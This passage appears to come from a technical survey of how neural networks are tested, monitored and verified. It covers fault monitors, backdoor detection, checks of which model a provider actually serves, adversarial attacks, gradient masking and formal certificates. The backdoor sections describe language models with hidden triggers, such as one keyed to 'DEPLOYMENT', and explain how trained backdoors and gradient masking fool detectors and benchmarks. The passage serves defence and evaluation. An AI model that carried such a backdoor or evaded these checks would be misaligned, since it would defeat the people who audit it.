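The corrupted model has a 74 per cent chance of triggering an alarm within its first three inferences. At ten inferences a second, a healthy model would trigger a new false alarm about every eight minutes, which is too often for many uses. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six inferences would reduce false alarms to one in 9.2 million inferences, or one in nearly 11 days at that speed. That rule would still have a 93.6 per cent chance of catching the corrupted model within twelve inferences.

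TERMon is much less useful against bad inputs. It flagged 13.6 per cent of the pictures of house numbers mentioned earlier. Among adversarial images that fooled the classifier, it flagged 16.1 per cent of those made with the many-step PGD attack and 1.3 per cent of those made with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is barely above the false-positive rate. These attackers did not know about the monitor, and one who did could try to keep all eight measurements in range.

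Using a separate activation range for each class helped detect PGD attacks. A single range for all classes flagged only 4.1 per cent of the attacked images. An attack that makes the classifier label a cat as a truck may leave activations that are normal for a cat but unusual for a truck. The single range detected weight faults just as well as the separate ranges did.

Measuring more of the network did not reliably improve detection. Under heavy corruption, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged 66.4 per cent of inferences when it used the same eight measurements, but only 1.3 per cent when it used 128 average activations from the last convolutional layer. The many nearly normal values diluted the few abnormal ones.

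The fault results come from random flips in one small network. An attacker would choose the flips and might find harmful ones that leave the measurements normal. The prototype also computes the measurements in software, and only the check runs on separate hardware, so compromised software could send the monitor false values. The paper excludes this case.

### A backdoor in a correctly signed model

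A signature identifies who released a model but does not show that its training was clean. If an attacker slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the developer may sign the resulting model in good faith.

Backdoors can also enter after the developer has signed the weights. People who run open language models on their own computers usually download a quantised copy, whose weights someone, often a third party, has rounded to fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this third party can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy. To link the copy to the original weights, a user would have to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

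Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. All of them left out details of the software build, such as compiler settings, that are needed to repeat the conversion from the original weights. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. An exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the model during conversion. If the original weights are malicious, the files will still match and the converted model will be malicious too.

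Finding a backdoor that was in the original therefore means examining how the model behaves, either on live inputs or before use.

#### Mixing inputs

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed a runtime monitor that blends each incoming image with several clean ones and checks how much the predictions vary. A blend of a 30 sign with other signs is ambiguous, so the classifier's answers should vary. A backdoor trigger often survives the blending and keeps forcing the same answer. The score is the average entropy of the confidence scores over $N$ blends $x_n$:

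$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_n)\log_2 p_k(x_n).$$

Confidence scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.57 bits, while scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.16 bits. A low average entropy triggers the alarm, and operators can set the threshold using only clean images.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and overriding the rest of its content. An attacker who controls training can train a backdoor that evades it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a backdoored model whose predictions had matching entropy on blended images with and without the trigger, so no threshold could separate them. STRIP can still catch simple triggers, but it can't reliably catch those of an attacker who prepared for it.

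#### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, inspects the model before use and needs no example of the trigger. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign images of other classes to $t$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels change, $\Delta$ is the pattern placed there, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large patch. Making the network classify arbitrary signs as "80" normally takes a large patch, but a small one is enough if an attacker has trained the network to output "80" whenever a small square appears.

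The method then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. With $s_t$ for the size of the patch, *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes an anomaly index based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. In its usual form it is

$$\text{index}_t = \frac{\lvert s_t - \text{median}(s)\rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

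Suppose five classes need patches of 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the class with the 20-pixel patch has an index of 5.4, above the usual threshold of 2. If the sizes for clean classes followed a normal curve, about 2.3 per cent would fall far enough below the median to cross that threshold by chance, and a clean model with ten classes would have roughly a 21 per cent chance of a false alarm.

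Neural Cleanse can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that it can find highly effective "triggers" for classes with no backdoor. One of these on CIFAR-10 looked like an aeroplane, and the classifier output "airplane". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, discusses such accidental triggers as "natural trojans". The search can also get stuck and miss the small patches that the method was designed to find.

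Larger triggers are harder to reconstruct, as *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the method also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class, and checking a model with 1,286 classes takes 5.2 hours. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports backdoored CIFAR-10 models whose index stayed below 2. A small reconstructed patch is a good reason to investigate a model, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

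#### Triggers in text

In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase, and there are too many phrases to try them all. A scanner from Microsoft instead uses the fact that models tend to memorise their training examples. It extracts memorised text, looks for recurring fragments and ranks them by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be around 20 per cent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

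*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which can find text close to a backdoor's trigger. One test model repeated a hostile sentence whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method's top-ranked group of prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of the prompts set off the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to work out the exact trigger.

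### Testing which model a provider serves

A customer of an online service receives text but cannot inspect the weights, so the model name is, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) puts it, a claim. The provider may be running an older, smaller or quantised version, or the right model with a software fault.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the service's answers with answers from the published weights. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, the two-sample test described earlier for drift, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two answers from the published model agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 12, and an answer from the published model and one from the service agree at 9. The statistic is then $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$. As with drift, shuffling the answers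 shows whether chance could explain that value.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for under a dollar each, and flagged 11 of them, compared with the one or two expected by chance. A flag does not prove that the provider swapped the model, because different software or settings can also change the answers.

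The test is weaker against small or partial changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. For larger models, detection fell to about the false-positive rate when the provider used the quantised version for only a fifth of requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses partial substitution by estimating the share of requests that a reseller diverts to another model.

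Simpler checks did worse in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name failed because a hidden instruction could change the answer. Providers can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) includes such providers in its threat model, along with more determined ones who try to imitate the real model's answers.

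Substitution seems to be a problem among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 papers, and audited three of them. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Of the 24 model endpoints tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. The paper treats a match with another model as supporting evidence rather than proof, and a pass as valid only for the period of the test.

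### Verifying individual answers

Researchers have also developed ways to check individual answers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that language models choose tokens partly at random. The software adds random noise to each token's raw score and picks the highest total. If the provider and a verifier with the same weights share the seed that generates the noise, they should nearly always pick the same token. When they differ, the score is the gap between the verifier's token $\hat t$ and the provider's token $t^*$:

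$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell$ is a raw score, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature, which controls how much the noise counts. Suppose the verifier's totals are 6.2 for "stop", 6.1 for "halt" and 2.0 for "go". If the provider returned "halt", the gap is 0.1, which rounding differences between graphics cards could explain. A gap of 4.2 for "go" would be suspicious.

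In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999. A small change in temperature was harder to detect in one model when the trusted runs came from different types of graphics card. Customers can already use the method on open models without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. The method could also help honest providers find faults like the one Karvonen and colleagues mention in Anthropic's service, which went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

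If the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantisation. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider could write any text, run it through the right model afterwards and send the resulting activations. The record therefore shows that the text and activations are consistent but doesn't prove that the model wrote the text.

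Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer, for closed models running at full speed.

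Hardware attestation is much faster. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in a trusted execution environment on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 3 per cent fewer tokens per second and took 16 per cent longer to return the first one. The provider has to offer attestation. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and needs a reliable hash of the right weights.

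*From Models to Services* (2026) surveys defences against dishonest providers, of which only Model Equality Testing works without the provider's cooperation. Customers of a closed model have no published weights to compare with, so they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not whether the service ever ran the stated model.

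## Testing a classifier before release

Developers usually begin by testing a classifier on a held-out test set, which is labelled data that they kept out of training. If it classifies 9,100 of 10,000 held-out pictures correctly, its accuracy on similar pictures is about 91 per cent, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Even if it makes no mistakes, its failure rate could be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up in the test.

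With a true failure rate of $p$, the chance that $n$ independent random tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. A fleet of cars that reads a million signs a day could still misread 300 of them. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the developers would need to test the classifier on three million labelled signs without a failure.

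The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Ten thousand video frames from 100 approaches to a sign are closer to 100 tests than to 10,000, because the frames of one approach tend to succeed or fail together. With 100 tests, the bound is 3 per cent. The bound is also invalid if the developers adjust the model after seeing the results and then retest it on the same pictures.

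Even a valid bound doesn't limit what an attacker can do, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails on a single 32-bit number. A million random tests would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of finding that number. If they miss it, the bound correctly puts the failure rate below three in a million, but an attacker who has read the code can still enter the number. Image classifiers have this problem on nearly every picture. The undefended network on RobustBench classifies 94.78 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none of them under attack.

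### Tests that need no new labels

Labelling is expensive and sometimes hard even for experts. Pei and colleagues point out that a security professional may have to run a program to find out whether it is malicious. Two kinds of test need no new labels because they check whether answers are consistent.

Metamorphic testing applies a transformation $T$ that should leave the correct answer unchanged and checks whether

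$$f(T(x)) = f(x).$$

A tester can find errors in a traffic-sign classifier without knowing the correct answers by comparing its answers for each picture and a slightly darker copy. Slight darkening doesn't change which sign the picture shows, so if the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. If 300 of 10,000 pairs disagree, the classifier made at least 300 errors in 20,000 answers. It may have made many more, because a classifier that reads a 30 sign as 80 in both versions passes the test.

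*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two tools for testing networks that steer cars. DeepTest shifts, rotates and otherwise distorts road images, while DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow. The tester has to allow a small difference in steering angle, since a slightly different picture can reasonably lead to a slightly different angle.

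The transformation must preserve the correct answer. Rotating a handwritten 6 far enough turns it into a 9, and mirroring a "turn left" sign changes its meaning. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepTest and DeepXplore turned many road scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" these tools report are not mistakes by the network.

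Differential testing gives the same input to several models trained for the same task. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. DeepXplore searches for such disagreements by altering an image on which all the models agree. It picks one model, $j$, and adjusts the image to raise

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)_c - \lambda_1 F_j(x)_c + \lambda_2\, h_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)_c$ is the confidence of model $k$ in the class $c$ that they agreed on. The last term rewards activating a unit $n$ that no test has activated yet, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. Suppose two models both read a sign as "30" with a confidence of 0.9. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and without the last term, the total is zero. If a darker version lowers the confidences to 0.8 and 0.3, the total rises to 0.5, and the second model probably now prefers another class.

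DeepXplore, a testing tool by Pei and colleagues, found an average of one error a second on an ordinary laptop across 15 models for image classification, driving and malware detection. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. Retraining on the inputs that caused errors improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

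Differential testing misses errors that the models share. Suppose two models each get 5 per cent of inputs wrong. If their errors are independent, disagreements reveal at least 95 per cent of the first model's errors. If the models learned from the same data and the second repeats four fifths of the first's errors, disagreements reveal only a fifth of them.

### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. It doesn't work for neural networks, because almost any input runs all the code. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input reached 100 per cent code coverage in most of their systems but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the units. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input activates above a threshold $t$. For a set of tests $\mathcal{T}$ and a set of units $N$,

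$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : h_n(x) > t \ \text{for some } x \in \mathcal{T}\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

Here is the calculation for a network with six units and two test images, with activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Coverage, $t=0$ | Coverage, $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
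| Image B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Both | | | | | | | 5/6 | 3/6 |

Adding image B raises coverage at either threshold. Unit 5 stays inactive, so the tester would look for an image that activates it. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold, which has no obvious right value.

Coverage is useful only if tests that activate more units also find more faults. To check this, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activation over more units. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks that read digits, classify photographs or steer cars. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network.

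Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and both came from the same network and attack at neighbouring thresholds. Thirty-three were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural and the network's predictions less varied. In one test suite of handwritten digits, raising coverage by about 40 per cent led the network to label 45 per cent of the images as eights.

The experiment is better evidence against using coverage as a goal than against measuring it. The coverage term competes with the attack for the same small changes to the image, so adding it should reduce attack success somewhat. Average success fell from 65 per cent without the term to 35 per cent at its highest weight. The study also counts only successful attacks as faults, although a tester may care more about fog or unusual signs. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests simply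 to increase coverage, but they do not call coverage useless.

Two other papers give reasons to doubt that coverage is a useful measure for testing neural networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage testing tools probably find faults because of their attack-like search, not because of their coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title.

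#### What came after neuron coverage

Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but none has become the accepted replacement. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several finer measures. One is $k$-multisection coverage, which divides each unit's range on the training data into $k$ sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a unit ranges from 0 to 10 in training and $k$ is 5, three tests that give values of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, or 40 per cent. Boundary coverage counts values outside the training range, which also trigger a box monitor in use.

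Surprise coverage measures how far a test's activations lie from those of the training data, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance, and checks whether the tests include a wide range of distances. Input domain coverage uses a separate network, not the one under test, to describe each image by a few features, and counts the combinations of features that the tests include. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that this measure correlates strongly with the number of faults found.

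Kim and colleagues examine one of the most elaborate alternatives, Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely activations vary within each layer and how they vary together. For a single unit, NLC is the variance of its activations across the tests. Two tests with activations of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the original two tests.

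NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final value of 62.5, and starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell how much remains untested.

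### Searching for errors with a simulated attack

Coverage tools look for variety, whereas attack tools look directly for an error within a perturbation budget. Trying every possible change would take far too long, so most tools follow the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats the fast gradient sign attack in smaller steps:

1. Start from the test image, usually with a small random change.
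2. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the model's error.
3. If a value has moved further than the budget allows, set it back to the limit.
4. Repeat until the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out, then perhaps try again from another random start.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the correction in step 3, each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

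A pixel might start at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 3. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 103, 106 and then 109, which the tool sets back to 108.

A successful search proves that the model fails on that image, because anyone can check the altered picture. A failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current image. The search can get stuck where every small step lowers the error, even if the model misclassifies another altered version within the budget. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound, and only a certificate can give a lower bound.

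Testers can tighten the estimate of robust accuracy by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 per cent of images, and both succeed on 30 per cent. Either attack alone gives an estimate of 60 per cent, but the model classifies only 50 per cent of images correctly under both. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows this practice with single-step and many-step attacks, then runs AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

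### Libraries of attacks

Testers can use several free software packages instead of programming the attacks themselves. CleverHans and Foolbox provide attacks that testers can run on their own models. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, covers more threats, with tools for evasion, poisoning, extraction and attacks that reveal training data, as well as some defences. NIST's Dioptra is a platform for running such tests as repeatable experiments and recording the model, data and settings used for each result.

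These packages go out of date as the software they depend on changes. CleverHans 4.0, for example, dates from 2021. Before relying on any of the four, a tester should check when it was last updated and whether it works with the model's framework. A good way to try out a package is to attack an undefended classifier at a standard budget. If the classifier's accuracy stays well above zero, the tester has probably set up the attack incorrectly.

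### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designers who choose and tune their own attacks can, even unintentionally, make a defence look strong. AutoAttack removes most of that choice. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training error;
- a second version that reduces the lead of the correct class, measured relative to the spread of the raw scores;
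- an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's outputs.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of models based on AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench also invites other researchers to submit attacks designed for particular models. If one of these attacks lowers a model's score, the ranking uses the lower score. RobustBench does not accept models that make random choices or solve an optimisation problem while they classify an image, because fixed attacks tend to overestimate the robustness of such models.

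These are the leading results in 2026, all for a limit on the change to each colour value:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Models ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 38 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | about 60% | | 30 |

The CIFAR scores come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings, and the model counts come from *VanillaBench* (2026). On ImageNet, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a Swin-L network by Xu and colleagues first. Zaremba and colleagues cite 71 per cent for the same budget, but for a much larger model. CodeSOTA lists a lower record on CIFAR-10, which is the score of the fourth-placed model.

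The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model was adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. It misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and attacks fool it on another 1,997, so its robust accuracy is 73.71 per cent. That is almost 30 points higher than the 44.04 per cent of the original PGD-trained network from 2018. None of the ranked models is newer than 2024, perhaps because progress has slowed or because fewer researchers submit their models.

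Small differences in the ranking mean little. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking uses all 10,000 CIFAR test images but only 5,000 ImageNet images. The margin of error from sampling alone is about 0.9 points either way for the CIFAR-10 leader's score, and 1.4 points for a score of 60 per cent on ImageNet. These margins don't include errors that a better attack might find.

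*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions how relevant the RobustBench ranking is to practice. It reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all AutoAttack images at a perturbation size of 8/255, and that results on tiny CIFAR images do not carry over to larger ones. The detection result mainly concerns attackers who are unaware of the detector, because AutoAttack does not try to evade one. The objection about image size is stronger for anyone testing a road-sign reader.

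### Defences that defeat the test

A defence can score well by making the gradient useless without removing the errors. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. Larger changes within the budget can still push some values to the next level and fool the classifier. Researchers call this obfuscated or masked gradients. Randomness in the network can have a similar effect, because the gradient changes direction on each run.

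Very large raw scores also hide the gradient. For two classes, the gradient of the usual training error with respect to the correct class's lead $z$ has the size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}.$$

At a lead of 1.1, this is 0.25. At a lead of 110, it is about $10^{-48}$, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. The two networks could still give the same answers, because multiplying every raw score by 100 never changes which score is highest.

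Defensive distillation, an early defence, masked gradients in this way. It trains a second network on the softened confidence scores of a first, so that the second network's raw scores are very large in use. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of one attack from 95 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent, and attribute this to gradients smaller by a factor of $10^{30}$. This result is a typical sign of masked gradients, though they describe it as a remarkable improvement. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the defence with attacks that used the raw scores.

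In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. When a defence used rounding or a similar step, they ran the classifier as usual but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. When a defence used a random network, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

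In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues consider obfuscation ineffective against white-box attackers but say it still offers some protection against others, especially if the defender can stop them from building a substitute model. An attacker with a substitute can use its gradients, which the defence doesn't hide.

AutoAttack avoids some of these traps. Its second attack is unaffected by multiplying the raw scores, and Square Attack needs no gradient. But it can still overestimate robustness. Four entries on RobustBench add something to a network that is also in the ranking, so their scores can be compared with those of the original:

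| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the activations, which flattens the gradient. In all four cases, the addition appeared to improve robustness by one to five points under AutoAttack, but left the network slightly less robust than the original under the best known attack. The attacks on MeanSparse used the smooth approximation described above, and the attack on the Neural ODE block used images that PGD generated on the original network. Someone had to devise each of these attacks, so a good AutoAttack score is not enough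 to show that a new kind of defence works.

A few simple checks can reveal masked gradients:

- An attack with many steps should fool the model at least as often as an attack with one step.
- An attack that uses the gradient should do at least as well as one that uses only the outputs. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, a gradient-based attack plus 30 runs of Square Attack cut robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 18.50 per cent to 7.40 per cent.
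- Accuracy should fall to chance level or below at a very large budget. If every colour value can move by 128 of its 255 steps, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so a ten-class model cannot stay right on more than about a tenth of a balanced test set.

If a model fails one of these checks, the attack is too weak and the measured robustness is unreliable, but passing them all doesn't prove that the attack is strong.

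### What a test report should contain

A reader can judge a robustness figure only if the report describes the test that produced it. Besides the fully informed attack and the published code that Carlini and Wagner ask for, a sound report covers at least these points:

- the exact model, ideally with a hash of its weights, and any filter or detector in front of it;
- the source and number of the test images, whether the developers had used them before, and the accuracy on clean images with its margin of error;
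- the metric and budget, and what the attacker knows about the model and its defences;
- each attack with its number of steps and restarts, and the share of images that survive all of them;
- the results of the checks for masked gradients;
- where possible, the model's weights, so that others can try a stronger attack.

A report should also give results for several perturbation budgets, because a result at one budget doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 47 per cent at 8/255, and one trained with a faster method called FreeAT had 40 per cent. At 16/255, the PGD network's accuracy was 22 per cent and the FreeAT network's was zero.

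The CIFAR-10 leader correctly classifies 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 test images under the best known attacks, which can change each colour value by up to 8/255. Calling it "73.71 per cent robust" overstates this result, because better attacks could lower the figure and the test doesn't cover stickers, fog or larger changes.

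## Proving that small changes cannot alter the output

Attack tests give an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certificates can give a lower one. For one model $f$, one input $x$, one metric and one budget $\epsilon$, a certificate is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon .$$

If any of the four changes, the proof no longer applies. A certificate for one picture of a 30 sign doesn't cover the next camera frame, unless that frame differs from the first picture by no more than the budget.

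A verifier is a program that searches for a proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the model's output. It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an altered input that changes the output), or run out of time. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the model's accuracy under the best known attack.

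### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$, the change to a single pixel value, scaled so that the budget allows anything from −1 to 1. Its two units compute $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$. The lead of "30" over "80" is $1.5 - h_1 - h_2$, and the network answers "30" as long as this lead is positive.

The simplest verifiers pass intervals through the network instead of numbers. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the output stays the same. The true minimum is 0.5, but interval arithmetic misses it by treating the units as independent. They can't both reach 1, since $h_1$ reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and $h_2$ only at $x = -1$. In a deep network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

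Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound:

| Case | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| $x \ge 0$ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| $x \le 0$ | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The two cases cover every allowed change, and the lead is positive in both, which completes the proof. But every unit whose input can be either positive or negative may need a split, and 30 such units give about a billion combinations.

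Linear bounds can often avoid splits. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example, this gives $h_1 \le (1+x)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels $x$, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 1 and the lead is at least 0.5. Modern verifiers typically compute linear bounds first and split the problem only where these fail, a method known as branch and bound.

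### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017. It extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear problems, to networks of this kind and postponed case splits for as long as possible. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. An overlapping team published Marabou in 2019, adding support for more types of network and for parallel computing.

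α,β-CROWN moved most of the work to graphics cards. It computes linear bounds for many cases at once. The α stands for adjusting the slopes of the bounding lines to make them as tight as possible, and the β for a way of including the conditions of each split in the bounds.

The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have since solved all 186 queries within the competition's limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

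The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won in 2026 by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

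The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters per network | Time limit per query | Queries | Proven | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 |
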